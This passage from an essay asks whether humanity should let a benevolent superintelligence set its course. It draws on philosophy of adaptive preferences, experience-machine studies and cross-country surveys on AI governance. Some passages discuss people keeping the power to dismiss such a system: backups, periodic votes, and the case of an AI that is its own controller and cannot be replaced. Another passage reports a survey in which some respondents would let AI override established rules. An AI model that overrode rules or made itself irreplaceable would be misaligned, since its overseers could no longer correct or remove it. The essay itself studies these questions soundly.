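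Bachmann and colleagues suggest setting numerical standards with methods that use the median, which limits the influence of extreme or tactical votes. Suppose five regions say how much of Earth's land should stay wild, and they answer 10%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 100%. The median is 40%. If the region that wants 10% says 0% to pull the result down, the median stays at 40%, while the average would fall from 46% to 44%. The superintelligence could then work out how to protect that 40%.

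Bachmann and colleagues also describe precisely what it means for a system to ignore people. They treat an AI system as a function *f*(*X*, *P*₁, …, *P*ₙ), where *X* is the situation and each *P* is what one person or group says it wants. If the result is the same whatever anyone says, the function reduces to *f*(*X*). Such a system treats everybody equally by ignoring them all, which they compare to an extreme form of dictatorship. The superintelligence in the provided future works this way when it makes decisions about Mars, the wilderness and the genome. Researchers could test another system by changing what people ask for and checking whether the result changes.

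This framework deals more with how people set ends than with how they keep final authority. Bachmann and colleagues leave monitoring after a system's release to wider regulation, though that is when people would decide whether to dismiss it. They also exclude the system's controller from the people whose preferences it takes in, because the controller decides what function to build. If a superintelligence were its own controller, people could influence every result and still be unable to replace it.

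### Whether the last word would be empty

A critic could accept all this and still say that people's final authority would be a formality. People wouldn't know when to dismiss a superintelligence they couldn't understand, and if they depended on it, dismissing it would do them too much harm.

The worry about understanding applies only to decisions that people can't judge by their results. Football supporters can tell that a manager is failing without being able to coach. Similarly, people could see whether they liked the cities on Mars without knowing how the superintelligence designed them. But they couldn't judge a fleet of spacecraft that way if it wouldn't reach another galaxy for three million years. They would depend on the superintelligence's explanation, and their verdict might only repeat it. They could still refuse to send the fleet, or wait until they understood more.

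People's judgment must also keep making a difference. Raz argued that a person who follows an authority still relies on herself, because her own judgment led her to recognise it. Kirby replies that this holds only if an authority needs its subjects to believe, on reliable grounds, that it is legitimate, and that parts of Raz's work imply an authority doesn't need this. Suppose the first generation recognised the superintelligence's authority and their great-grandchildren came to doubt it. If the superintelligence kept ruling because it was in fact the best ruler, the great-grandchildren would no longer be relying on their own judgment. A vote every ten years on whether to keep it would prevent this, as long as people could survive voting no.

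David Hume described a man carried onto a ship against his will, who obeys the captain because he would otherwise have to jump into a stormy sea. Hume denied that staying aboard amounts to consent. A civilisation whose food, power and medicine would fail within a week of dismissing its superintelligence would be in much the same position, even if its ancestors had willingly chosen to rely on it. If dismissing it would instead make people 5% poorer for a decade, they would have a real choice.

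To keep the power to choose a different future, people would need backups, such as a second AI system able to take over, engineers who could run a power grid themselves, and regular practice at both. These would cost money and perhaps lead to some deaths. If the AI were benevolent, nobody would need the backups for safety, so their main benefit would be the power to choose. People who would give up 1% of their income for that power value authorship at least that much, while those who would give up nothing would probably be content with the future the AI provides, even if they like the idea of having the last word.

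## Whether people served by AI could judge what they had lost

Suppose people decide that the backups cost too much, and a superintelligence then sets humanity's course for two hundred years. A researcher asks ten thousand people living then whether they mind. Nearly all of them say no, and many find the question odd. They answer sincerely, and nobody has drugged or threatened them.

Their answers would be good evidence that their lives go well, but weaker evidence that they have lost nothing.

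One difficulty is choosing what to ask people. Governments sometimes nudge people, which means steering their choices by the way the options are presented. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew 2022) discusses a test proposed by Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, which a nudge passes if people would approve of it afterwards, fully informed and thinking clearly. Pettigrew points out that someone who wants to be the author of her own life may be glad she chose the salad without being glad that an official steered her towards it. So the researcher should ask people whether they are glad that a machine chose the cities on Mars, as well as whether they like the cities.

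Even if they are glad of that too, their approval is hard to interpret, because the arrangement has shaped the values they use to judge it. Pettigrew imagines a government that nudges a man into adopting a child, though he would rather stay childless. He comes to love the child and is sincerely glad of the nudge. The nudge passes the test of later approval, but only because it gave him new values.

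Alexis de Tocqueville described a whole people in this condition in the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840). He feared that democracies might come under a mild despotism, a government that provides for citizens' security, manages their main concerns and is happy for them to enjoy themselves. Unlike a father who prepares his children for adulthood, it keeps citizens children for good. They still elect their guardians from time to time, and console themselves for being dependent by thinking that they chose those guardians. Like Mill, Tocqueville feared that such people would gradually stop thinking and acting for themselves, so their contentment would not have reassured him.

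The despotism Tocqueville describes works through endless small rules about daily life, whereas the superintelligence leaves private life alone. The inhabitants of the provided future would constantly use their judgment about jobs, marriages and quarrels with the neighbours. They would be better judges of their situation than Tocqueville's citizens, but they would never have decided anything large together. They could truthfully say that they didn't miss doing so without knowing what it was like.

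### Sour grapes

In La Fontaine's version of an old fable, a starving fox sees ripe grapes, can't reach them, and declares them too green. In *Sour grapes* (Elster 2016, first published in 1983), the social theorist Jon Elster uses the fable to ask why satisfying people's wants should be the standard of justice if people adjust their wants to what they can get. The fox would say he loses nothing if we keep the grapes from him, but he thinks they are sour only because he can't have them, so his opinion is a poor reason to withhold them.

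Elster contrasts such adaptive preferences with deliberate character planning. A Stoic or a Buddhist who trains himself to want less knows what he is doing and why, while the fox's tastes change without his noticing. Elster also thought that people who adapt without noticing tend to disparage what they can't have, while people who plan their characters tend to find more to like in what they can. The researcher could therefore listen to how contented people talk about the past. If they insist that parliaments only ever squabbled, their preferences may be adaptive like the fox's, although the complaint is partly true. If they admire the old assemblies but love the lives they have, there is less reason to suspect that their preferences are adaptive.

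Someone born six generations after the handover may never have wanted a say in humanity's course, unlike the fox in the fable, who wanted the grapes before he called them sour. *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences* (Terlazzo 2014) describes women in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh whom the philosopher Martha Nussbaum interviewed. They did not think it was bad to lack electricity, teachers and buses, because they had never known anything else, but hardly anyone would conclude that they had no use for these things.

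People who want self-authorship today may have adapted too. Nobody else has ever been available to run human affairs reliably well, so people have had to do it themselves and may have come to value it because they had no choice. After James Young Simpson began using chloroform for women in labour in 1847, some doctors defended the pain as natural and even beneficial, a view few people hold now. If self-authorship is like that pain, people will stop praising it once they have someone or something they trust to run their affairs. But something people once did out of necessity can also be worth doing when they no longer have to. For most of history, people who wanted music had to make it or find someone nearby who could, and many still sing now that recordings are everywhere.

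### When adaptation discredits a preference

If adaptation alone discredited a preference, few preferences would survive. Nussbaum gives the example of a child who gives up wanting to fly like a bird and is better off for it. To distinguish his case from that of the women in Andhra Pradesh, she relies on a list of goods that everyone is entitled to have within reach, including effective participation in the political choices that govern one's life. By that standard, the contentment of people in the provided future looks adaptive. But someone who cares only about how lives go would leave political participation off the list, or keep it only for its effects, so the same disagreement arises over what belongs on the list.

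In a narrower account from 2011, the philosopher Serene Khader counts a preference as inappropriately adaptive if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, the person formed it in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and we would expect them to change it in better conditions. Life in the provided future is excellent in every other way, so its inhabitants' contentment meets this definition only if having a say is itself part of basic flourishing. Researchers could, however, look for evidence on the third condition by observing whether people change their minds when they get what they lacked.

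Donald Bruckner argued in 2009 that many adaptive preferences are rational and worth pursuing. His test is whether a person endorses the preference on reflection, however it arose. Contented people in 2300 might learn the whole history of the handover and still endorse their contentment, and people now might think hard about chloroform and still endorse their wish for humanity to author its own future. Both preferences would pass, so neither group could dismiss the other's as irrational, but the test wouldn't show which future is better.

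Terlazzo warns that wrongly dismissing someone's preferences as adaptive may also mean dismissing her capacity as a moral agent. A defender of self-authorship would be in an awkward and condescending position if they told ten billion people that their considered opinions of their own lives do not count. In *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* (Terlazzo 2018), she argues that the same adaptive preference can be bad for its holder from one point in time and unobjectionable from another. On a similar view, people today could be right that a future provided by AI would be a loss, even if the people living in it were also right that it was not.

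### What people now cannot imagine

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) gives reasons to doubt that people now could settle the matter by imagining what it is like to be served by AI. Some experiences teach a person something she could not have learned in any other way, such as what durian tastes like. Some change what she cares about. Having a child often does both. Paul's best-known example is an offer to become a vampire. Your friends have all accepted, and they tell you that it is wonderful and that no mere human can understand why. You can't work out how much you would like it by imagining it. You also can't simply rely on your friends, because becoming vampires turned them into people who enjoy being vampires.

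A handover to a superintelligence may be less mysterious than that for the people who live through it. A dentist who votes every few years has no noticeable influence on humanity's course, and she could probably picture an ordinary working day after the handover quite well. She would find it much harder to picture having grown up where nobody had ever thought the future was theirs to argue about. Had she grown up there, she might read history differently, feel no public duties beyond her street, and teach her children to hope for different things.

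The transformation would mostly happen to a people over generations, and perhaps no single person would notice it. Paul's advice is that someone facing a transformative choice can ask whether she wants to discover who she would become. That advice is hard to apply here, because most of the generation that chose the handover would be dead before there was much to discover.

### Weighing the generations

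If people's values will change, they have to decide which values, present or future, should guide the choice. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) describes Aneri, who can train as a police officer or take a conservation job. She now values conformity only slightly more than self-direction, so police work would frustrate her because it leaves very little room for self-direction. But she knows people's values tend to adapt to their work. As a police officer, she would come to value conformity more, and the job would then suit her slightly better than conservation would suit her now.

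Pettigrew's solution, as he explains in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, is to treat himself as a collective of selves with different values. He scores each option by taking a weighted average of how much his past, present and future selves value it, where the future self is the one that the option would produce. We can do the same for humanity, with invented ratings out of 100:

| Option | Past generations | People now | Future people living under it |
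|---|---|---|---|
| Keep self-authorship | 80 | 70 | 70 |
| Hand over to the superintelligence | 40 | 50 | 90 |

Suppose past generations get a weight of 0.1, people now 0.5 and future people 0.4. Keeping self-authorship scores 8 + 35 + 28 = 71, and handing it over scores 4 + 25 + 36 = 65. If people now get 0.2 and future people get 0.7, keeping it still scores 71, but handing it over scores 4 + 10 + 63 = 77. With the past fixed at 0.1, handing it over scores higher once the weight on future people passes 0.55.

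The weight given to past generations can also change the result. With weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, handing over wins by 73 to 71. If we move 0.2 from people now to past generations, self-authorship wins by the same margin. Pettigrew thinks a past self can earn weight by making sacrifices that benefit the present self. That might give some weight to people who went to prison for the right to vote, though it would be hard to say how much.

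The method clearly shows what people disagree about, but they can't use it to decide which future is better until they agree on the weights. It also treats the rating of 90 as given, though a superintelligence could raise that figure by bringing up people who were very easy to please. It is also unclear whether a 90 from someone in 2300 means as much as a 90 from someone now, and Pettigrew devotes a whole chapter to this problem. Finally, one generation would be choosing for others, whereas Aneri will live with the results of her own choice.

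Part of the 90 may also be unrelated to who is in charge. In another of Pettigrew's examples, Deborah has a virus that would very probably give any child she conceived now an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, she will have a different child, without that risk. If she doesn't wait, she will love the child she has and be glad she went ahead, but that later gladness is a bad reason for going ahead. After a handover, different couples would meet and have different children. Their descendants would owe their existence to the handover and could be glad of it for that reason alone.

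### The experience machine

The most thorough experiments on whether people would accept a pleasant life with something missing concern the experience machine, an imaginary device that supplies any experience on request. In *The Experience Machine* (Nozick 1974), the user floats in a tank and believes her experiences, such as writing a great novel, are real. Nozick expected people to refuse the machine because they want to actually do things and be a certain sort of person, not just have the experience of doing so.

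People who refuse may only be attached to the life they already have, which psychologists call status-quo bias. Felipe De Brigard therefore reversed the case. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, he asked students to imagine learning that their whole life so far had been a computer program, then asked whether they wanted to be unplugged. He told some students nothing about their real life, others that they were in a maximum-security prison, and others that they were rich artists in Monaco. Each version had 24 participants.

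In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) gave students Nozick's original case and another about a stranger, Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in the machine and half in reality, and enjoyed the machine far more. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) asked 81 people online about a revised version in which life in the machine and life in reality would be equally happy. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) asked 140 Americans about a machine that would give them a more enjoyable life, and another 101 about the same machine if all their family and friends were already in machines of their own.

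| Study | Case | Share choosing reality |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Nozick's original | 84% |
| De Brigard | Already in the machine, real life unknown | 54% |
| De Brigard | Already in the machine, real life in prison | 13% |
| De Brigard | Already in the machine, real life in Monaco | 50% |
| Weijers | Boris, machine more enjoyable | about 45% |
| Rowland | Boris, both equally happy | 90% |
| Weijers | Oneself, machine more enjoyable | 58% |
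| Weijers | The same, but family and friends have gone in | 32% |

De Brigard still thinks that status-quo bias and risk aversion may explain much of the refusal (*Reality Doesn't Matter*, 2025). Weijers breaks down the drop of about 40 points between Nozick's case and the first version of Boris into 16 points from removing distracting details, 12 from choosing for a stranger, and 12 from dividing the stranger's life equally between machine and reality. Only the equal division directly removes the status quo, although choosing for a stranger may also loosen people's attachment to their own lives. On these figures, status-quo bias accounts for 12 to 24 points.

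The philosopher Basil Smith objected that people who left the machine in De Brigard's cases might also lose everyone they had ever known. Weijers's later result supports him, since the share of people choosing reality fell by 26 percentage points when family and friends had gone into machines.

When pleasure was equal in Rowland's study, 73 of the 81 participants chose reality. Most people therefore seem to give reality some weight, and many in the earlier studies may have done so too but thought the extra pleasure worth more. In the terms used for self-authorship, their *w* may have been above zero but smaller than *d*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* calls the study badly flawed because participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good. That seems too harsh, because Rowland also asked for reasons, and only one of the 73 said that it made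 no difference which life Boris chose.

The tank differs greatly from the provided future. Someone in the tank writes no novel and may love nobody real, while people in the provided future write real novels, have real families and know who is in charge. A person could therefore refuse the tank without caring at all about who governs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a variation that is a little closer to the provided future. When Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with a pill that changes how people feel but leaves them in the real world, the share favouring pleasure rose from 29% to 53%. People may be readier to accept a provider that does not cut them off from reality.

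The closest case Nozick discusses is a "result machine", which produces in the world whatever results a person would have produced. He says little about it, but he finds "their living of our lives for us" the most disturbing thing about all such machines. A superintelligence that sets humanity's course would do this only for the life that people lead together, and nobody has tested whether that disturbs people in the same way.

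Researchers could test this by adapting De Brigard's reversal. Participants would imagine learning that a kindly superintelligence has secretly steered human history for the last five thousand years, including its wars, and that things would have gone about as well without it. It now offers to stop. If most people wanted it to carry on, the present wish for self-authorship would look like attachment to a familiar arrangement. Adapting Rowland's design would remove the familiar arrangement. Participants would advise a distant planet whose people had alternated between centuries of governing themselves and centuries of being served, and had been equally happy in both. However, the answers would still depend on participants accepting the story. In Weijers's test of Nozick's case, about a third of those who refused the machine gave reasons that ignored its terms, such as a fear that it would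 break. Guido Löhr found in 2018 that philosophers ignored such terms about as often as other people.

### Judges who have lived both ways

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), Mill wrote that the better of two pleasures is the one that all or almost all people who know both decidedly prefer, provided they are equally capable of enjoying each. He used this test to compare the pleasures of thinking with bodily pleasures, but people who had lived under both self-rule and a superintelligence would be useful judges of those two futures.

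Some people have lived in conditions that partly resemble being served by AI. Families who moved to Pullman, the model town that a railway-car manufacturer built near Chicago in the 1880s, got good houses, parks and a library, but almost no say in running the town. They could compare it with other places they had lived. But when the company cut wages in 1894 without lowering rents, a major strike followed, so their judgment of the town also reflected how its owner treated them. People who lived through the end of colonial rule can also compare, but few would call their former rulers trustworthy. Past providers were so unlike a benevolent AI that complaints about them could all be about bad treatment rather than the loss of self-government.

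Mill also thought that people who knew the higher pleasures but gave them up for lower ones had usually lost the capacity for the higher kind, which he compared to a tender plant. A defender of self-authorship could use this to discount every former citizen who came to like being served. Critics could answer that people who miss governing have failed to outgrow it. As with ideal advisors, whoever ran the test would have to decide who qualifies as a judge before hearing any verdicts.

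Staged trials could produce better judges. Suppose 60 towns volunteer, each with about 20,000 people. In half of them, an AI with an excellent record makes decisions about the budget, building, schools and transport for ten years, while residents keep all their personal freedoms. The other half keep governing themselves. Then the towns swap for another ten years. Each town keeps its engineers and clerks in practice so that it can resume governing itself, and an outside body can halt the trial if the AI does harm. At the end of each decade, residents say which arrangement they would choose if both worked equally well, and how large a tax cut would persuade them to accept the other.

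Comparing the two orders would help separate habit from learning. Elster noted that preferences formed by habit tend to reverse when circumstances do, while those formed by learning tend to last. If residents always favoured whichever arrangement they had at the time, we would learn little from their verdicts about its worth. If both groups of towns came to favour self-rule, including those whose second decade was under the AI, that would be strong evidence that the wish survives experience. If both became indifferent, that would be equally strong evidence that the wish fades. The groups might also divide according to which arrangement they had first, as Ana's two advisors did.

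The trials would test AI less severely than a real handover would. Residents would know that the arrangement was going to end, their country would still be governing itself, and anyone who hated it could move to the next town. Ten years is also too short to show what Tocqueville feared, so the best judges would be people who had grown up in a town served by AI and then spent years in a self-governing one. They would not have consented to the experiment as children, but no child consents to the government she is born under.

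If the towns did well, a region might try the arrangement, and later all of humanity might try it on one large question. Each trial would have a date for taking the power back. Only trials that ended could produce judges of this kind, because after a permanent handover nobody could return to self-rule and compare. People could remember it for a generation, and after that they could only read about it.

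## Whether the wish is shared across cultures

Danish and Vietnamese towns might react quite differently to being governed by an AI for ten years. If only the Danes wanted their councils back, we might suspect that the wish for self-authorship comes from growing up in a certain kind of society. Nobody has run such trials, so the evidence on culture comes from opinion surveys, experiments on choice, and philosophers with different ideas of good government.

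Three wishes are mixed together in much of this evidence. People may want to make their own choices, such as whom to marry. They may want their group to govern itself rather than be ruled by outsiders. Or they may want humans rather than machines to direct humanity's future, which is the wish in question here. Someone can have one of these wishes without another. For example, a woman who lets her parents choose her husband may still march for her country's independence.

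The wish for one's group to govern itself is not confined to the West, as the movements against colonial rule in Asia and Africa show. Manuel Quezon, who became president of the Philippines in 1935, liked to say that he would rather have a government run like hell by Filipinos than one run like heaven by Americans. He reportedly added that Filipinos could always change a bad government of their own. That is a good reason to want control over rulers who make mistakes, but we can't tell from it what he would have thought of a ruler who made none.

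### Mothers, classmates and strangers

In *Rethinking the Value of Choice* (1999), the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper gave anagrams to Anglo American and Asian American children aged seven to nine in San Francisco. Some children chose the kind of anagram and the colour of marker. An experimenter chose for a second group, and told a third group that their mothers had chosen. Anglo American children solved the most anagrams, and kept at them longest in their free time, when they had chosen for themselves. Asian American children did best when they thought their mothers had chosen.

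Iyengar and Lepper then used a computer game that taught arithmetic. They let some children choose details such as the name of their spaceship, and told others that their classmates or children from another school had voted on these details. Asian American children did best when they thought their classmates had chosen. Anglo American children again did best when they chose for themselves.

The wish to choose for oneself seems to vary with culture, even within one country. But the Asian American children cared a good deal about who chose for them, which fits a wish for one's own group to decide. They might be more willing to let an AI choose if it seemed to them more like a mother than a stranger.

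Psychologists who work on Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory interpret such results differently. They define autonomy as acting willingly, for reasons one accepts, which is not the same as acting independently, so a child who trusts her mother's choice can be autonomous. In 2003, Valery Chirkov, Ryan and colleagues asked 559 people in South Korea, Russia, Turkey and the United States why they followed various customs. In all four countries, people who followed them willingly tended to be happier than people who followed them under pressure, whether the customs favoured the individual or the group. In 2018, Yu, Levesque-Bristol and Maeda combined 36 samples from the United States and East Asia, with nearly 13,000 people. The correlation between feeling autonomous and well-being was about 0.46 and did not differ significantly between the two regions.

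These are correlations, and they may partly reflect happiness making people feel free. Even if autonomy benefits people everywhere, it doesn't follow that people everywhere want self-authorship, because many inhabitants of the provided future could live willingly under a plan they never chose. Someone who thinks that only outcomes matter could add autonomy to what a good superintelligence would provide.

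### Experts and strong leaders

The World Values Survey, which began its eighth wave in January 2024, asks people in many countries to rate different ways of governing. One is having experts, not the government, decide according to what they think is best for the country. Another is having a strong leader who doesn't have to bother with parliament and elections.

Pew Research Center's *Representative Democracy Remains a Popular Ideal* reports how people in 24 countries answered similar questions in 2023. In the median country, 77% thought that government by elected representatives would be good, 70% favoured direct votes on major issues, and 58% favoured rule by experts instead of elected officials. Only 26% favoured a strong leader unchecked by parliament or the courts, and 15% favoured military rule.

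Support for expert rule varies by country, but not along East-West lines. About eight in ten people favoured it in Hungary and India, but only about four in ten did in Brazil, France and Israel. Two-thirds of Indians and about half of Indonesians favoured rule by a strong leader, which generally had less support in richer countries.

Many people favour several systems at once. In a country that matched the median on both questions, with 77% approving of elected representatives and 58% of expert rule, at least 35% must have approved of both. These people may be expressing a hope for competent government more than a view about who is entitled to rule. Support for expert rule depends on how well people think experts have done lately. Among Americans who thought public health officials had handled the pandemic well, 59% favoured expert rule, compared with 35% of those who thought they had handled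 it badly.

These experts and leaders are all human, so the questions are about how a nation divides power among its own people. Someone could want experts to run the country but be appalled if those experts were machines.

### Confucian arguments for rule by the able

Several philosophers who draw on Confucian thought defend giving more power to able people. In *The China Model* (2015), Daniel Bell argues that villages and towns should hold elections, but that national leaders should be chosen by examinations and their record in lower posts. He thinks voters often know little about policy and neglect people who cannot vote, such as future generations and foreigners. In *Against Political Equality* (2019), Tongdong Bai would combine an elected chamber with one whose members qualify by merit. He adopts the ancient philosopher Mencius's idea that people can tell whether a government serves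 them well, even if many lack the time or ability to judge its policies.

Joseph Chan, in *Confucian Perfectionism* (2014), denies that anyone, including the people as a whole, has a natural right to rule. Much like Raz, he thinks authority is legitimate only if it serves the governed. But he also thinks that in a good political relationship the rulers care for the people and the people willingly accept them. He values elections partly because they can express this relationship, and he would add a second chamber of experienced public servants.

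These are reasoned positions that their holders could endorse after long reflection. They count against the idea that everybody must want an equal say. However, all three philosophers leave humans in charge. Under Bai's scheme, a country's own people would still choose its course, though some would have more influence than others.

That reply is weaker than it looks, because these theories are about choosing among human candidates. If officials should rule because they are able and good, a superintelligence that was more able and at least as good would seem to have a stronger claim to office. A Confucian could answer that rulers are also supposed to be moral examples, who show people how to be good humans by being good humans themselves. The care and acceptance that Chan describes may also have to be between people. If so, a Confucian would have a reason to want human rulers that doesn't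 depend on Western individualism.

### What people in China and the United States want from AI

In *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) analysed online answers from 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 people in China. Each participant read about one imaginary future AI that managed a home, looked after people's health, helped a team, taught, protected wildlife or ran a production line. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how important it was "for people to have control over" what the AI did and, separately, to have a sense of connection with it. They also chose between pairs of descriptions of their ideal AI.

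| | European Americans | African Americans | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control (1 to 5) | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| Importance of connection (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 |
| Prefer an AI with autonomy to one with little | 28% | 48% | 76% |
| Prefer the AI, not people, to set the terms on which they interact | 20% | 20% | 52% |

Ge and colleagues attribute the differences to how people see themselves. In their account, European Americans tend to see a person as separate from her surroundings and acting on them, whereas Chinese people more often see a person as part of her surroundings and responding to them. In a pilot study, they asked how much people should ideally influence their environment and how much it should influence them. Chinese participants gave the environment more influence than either American group did.

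The last row of the table is the hardest to reconcile with a universal wish for human control, because about half the Chinese participants were happy for the AI to set the terms. But a person could let a household AI take the lead and still want humans to decide whether to settle Mars. The Chinese average on control itself was well above the middle of the scale. Cultural group accounted for only about 5% of the variation in those answers, so they varied far more within groups than between them.

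The Chinese sample was also younger than the American one, and 70% of it was men. The differences in results remained when Ge and colleagues controlled for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI, though they warn that other differences between the samples could explain them.

### Seats in parliament for machines

A few surveys have measured support for giving political power to AI. In 2021, Spain's IE University asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about cutting the number of members of their national parliament and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data. NBC Washington reported that 51% of Europeans and about 75% of people in China favoured the idea, while 60% of Americans opposed it. IE University announced that over half of Europeans wanted to replace their national MPs with algorithms, but it had asked only about replacing some of them. The comparison with China is also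 difficult, because Chinese voters can't vote their national legislature out of office, so respondents there may feel they would lose very little by giving its seats to an AI.

*Democracy by algorithm* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2025) reports a November 2024 survey that asked people in Britain and Japan how far they would support "AI supporting parliamentarians to take better decisions" and "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians". The results cover 990 people in Britain and 2,117 in Japan, who answered on a scale from 1 (no support at all) to 5 (complete support). Support for AI helping parliamentarians averaged 2.12 in Britain and 2.48 in Japan. Support for AI or robots deciding for politicians averaged 1.40 in Britain, where nearly four in five people gave it no support at all, and 2.21 in Japan.

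People who feared AI were less willing to let it decide, and people who thought it beneficial were more willing. These attitudes explain little of why the Japanese were more accepting, because the two countries differ rather little in fear, expected benefits, confidence about using AI or trust. When each difference is multiplied by its estimated effect, together they account for only about 0.1 of the 0.81-point gap. The rest could reflect different values or different ways of using rating scales. Japanese respondents often avoid the ends of these scales, which would raise an average close to 1.

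People within a country also differ according to what they think democracy is for. *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence* (König, 2023) found that Germans were sceptical overall about AI in politics, and that those who valued participation or liberal checks on power were more sceptical than those who mainly wanted government to deliver results. In an earlier German experiment, described in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), people thought it more legitimate for AI to support human officials than to replace them, and consistently rejected decisions by AI alone.

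People in different countries may want humans to keep some control over AI even in war. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, about six military uses of AI. National differences were moderate, and people were mostly uneasy about machines that could kill with no human control. But people who saw greater risks in AI were more likely to support its military use, so fear of AI does not always lead people to keep it out of important decisions.

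People who tell a pollster that AI could govern may not vote for it. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) mentions a 2024 study in which more than 60% of participants approved of giving AI a quarter of the weight in political decisions and politicians the rest. It also reports that in Tama, a Tokyo suburb of 150,000 people, support for an "AI mayor" fell from one election to the next, to 516 votes in 2022. Voters may have rejected that particular candidate rather than the idea.

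### Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, runs regular online surveys called Global Dialogues, in which participants also respond to one another's ideas. The ninth round had 1,103 participants in 69 countries. The project asked them to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans, a scenario similar to the benevolent-AI case. Even so, 65.8% said that AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence.

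At least 45% of every demographic group agreed with the explanation that humans should decide because the decision affects them and not the AI. They may have meant that people whose lives are at stake will decide more carefully, or that people who live with a decision are entitled to make it even if someone else would decide more carefully. Only those who meant the second clearly value self-authorship. The question also leaves room for distrust, since an accurate AI could have an owner who misuses it.

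Few participants wanted other humans to decide for them either. Asked how they would like their community to make decisions, 49.7% wanted an AI to help them understand the issues while they decided, 8.4% wanted a human to decide on their behalf, and 3.7% wanted an AI to decide on their behalf. Yet large majorities in Pew's survey approved of elected representatives, who also decide on people's behalf. People evidently answer differently when they compare representation with deciding for themselves than when they judge it alone, so neither result is a good measure of how much they want self-rule.

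The sixth round asked about AI agents, which can make bookings, transfer money or negotiate for their users. It surveyed 1,032 people in August 2025, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*. The Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that about eight in ten preferred agents that asked permission in high-stakes matters, even if asking made the agents slower. Participants in Africa and the Middle East strongly wanted human oversight, so the concern is not confined to North America and Europe. But it was about their own money, health and families, and someone who wants an agent to ask before it spends her savings may be worried only about mistakes, not about who shapes humanity's future.

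In that round, 38% thought AI could make better decisions for them than their elected representatives. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports that 58% trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. In the project's *Democracy and AI*, 28% agreed that an AI should override established rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome. So most people in these surveys oppose AI rule, but a substantial minority would let AI do more than advise.

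### Why answers can mislead in both directions

People in different countries may disagree about AI because they expect different things from it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) draws on surveys by Ipsos and others in more than 30 countries. It finds that people in Southeast Asia are the most optimistic about AI and the most likely to trust their own governments to regulate it. People in North America and Europe expect less of AI and are more sceptical. People who expect AI to work well and governments to control it have less reason to object to giving it power, whatever they think about humanity authoring its own future.

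Suppose people in two countries give authorship the same weight, a *w* of 10. People in the first country expect AI to improve outcomes by 5, so they reject a handover. People in the second expect an improvement of 15, so they accept, even though they have the same values. People in a third country give authorship no weight but expect AI to make outcomes worse by 5. They also reject the handover, so a pollster would conclude that they share the first country's values.

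Agreement can also come from a shared bias. Nobody has lived under a trustworthy superintelligence, but people in every country know about bad rulers, and many have seen the same films about murderous machines. If people in every country opposed AI rule, they might all be generalising from the same unsuitable examples. Most societies once agreed, wrongly, that women should not govern.

Sampling can make agreement look wider than it is. The ninth Global Dialogue recruited participants through Prolific, an online research platform, and they were mostly urban and used to digital technology, with 67% under 35. Students in Nairobi and Toronto who take paid surveys may have more in common with each other than with their own grandparents. Regional averages are also unreliable. In the sixth round, participants in Asia had rather low confidence in government institutions, which seems to conflict with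 Stanford HAI's finding about Southeast Asia. But "Asia" includes very different countries, and trusting a government to regulate AI is not the same as trusting it in general.

Translation can also change the question. English uses "autonomy" for both a person's independence and a region's self-government, but Chinese usually has separate words, *zizhu* and *zizhi*, so the translator's choice determines which wish the question is about. Even the term "AI" can be misunderstood. Lau and Nugroho's *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* describes interviews with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and Britain, held to prepare a survey of more than 140 countries. Most of them took "AI" to mean chatbots, and an abstract definition confused them. If people imagine ChatGPT when a researcher asks about a superintelligence, they are judging a different proposal from the one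 the researcher meant.

Lau and Nugroho also found that people resisted choosing between hope and worry about AI, because many felt both. One woman in India was "70% hopeful and 30% worried". Someone could similarly welcome a superintelligence's cures but regret being ruled by it, and we would miss that regret if we only asked whether they supported it.

### A survey built for the question

The *PALS Master Questionnaire Wave 2* from SCRIPTS, a research group in Berlin, asks whose opinion should decide policy when citizens disagree with experts, elected politicians or strong leaders. People answer on a six-point scale, with citizens at one end. Adding a trustworthy AI to the list would show whether people resist it more than they resist human experts.

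A better survey would describe the self-authored and provided futures as equally good in every respect except who chose them. It would then change who did the choosing, leaving everyone free to run their own private life. The three wishes would lead to different answers:

| Who chooses the future | People who only want to run their own lives | People who want their nation to govern itself | People who want humans to direct the future |
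|---|---|---|---|
| Able people from their own country | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Able people from another country | Accept | Object | Accept |
| A trustworthy AI | Accept | Object | Object |

People who objected even to able rulers from their own country would want the decision to be shared more widely, as most people who want self-authorship probably do. Researchers could ask them whether it would be enough for many others to take part, or whether they would want a vote themselves.

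The interviewers would need to visit homes in villages as well as cities, and let people answer privately where criticising the government is risky. Speakers of each language should help write the questions from the start, rather than translate finished English ones. To correct for people who avoid the ends of scales, everyone could first rate the same short stories, such as one about a village council that asks residents before building a road and one about a council that never asks. Interviewers should also ask whether people believed the AI was trustworthy, and separately analyse the answers of those who did not.

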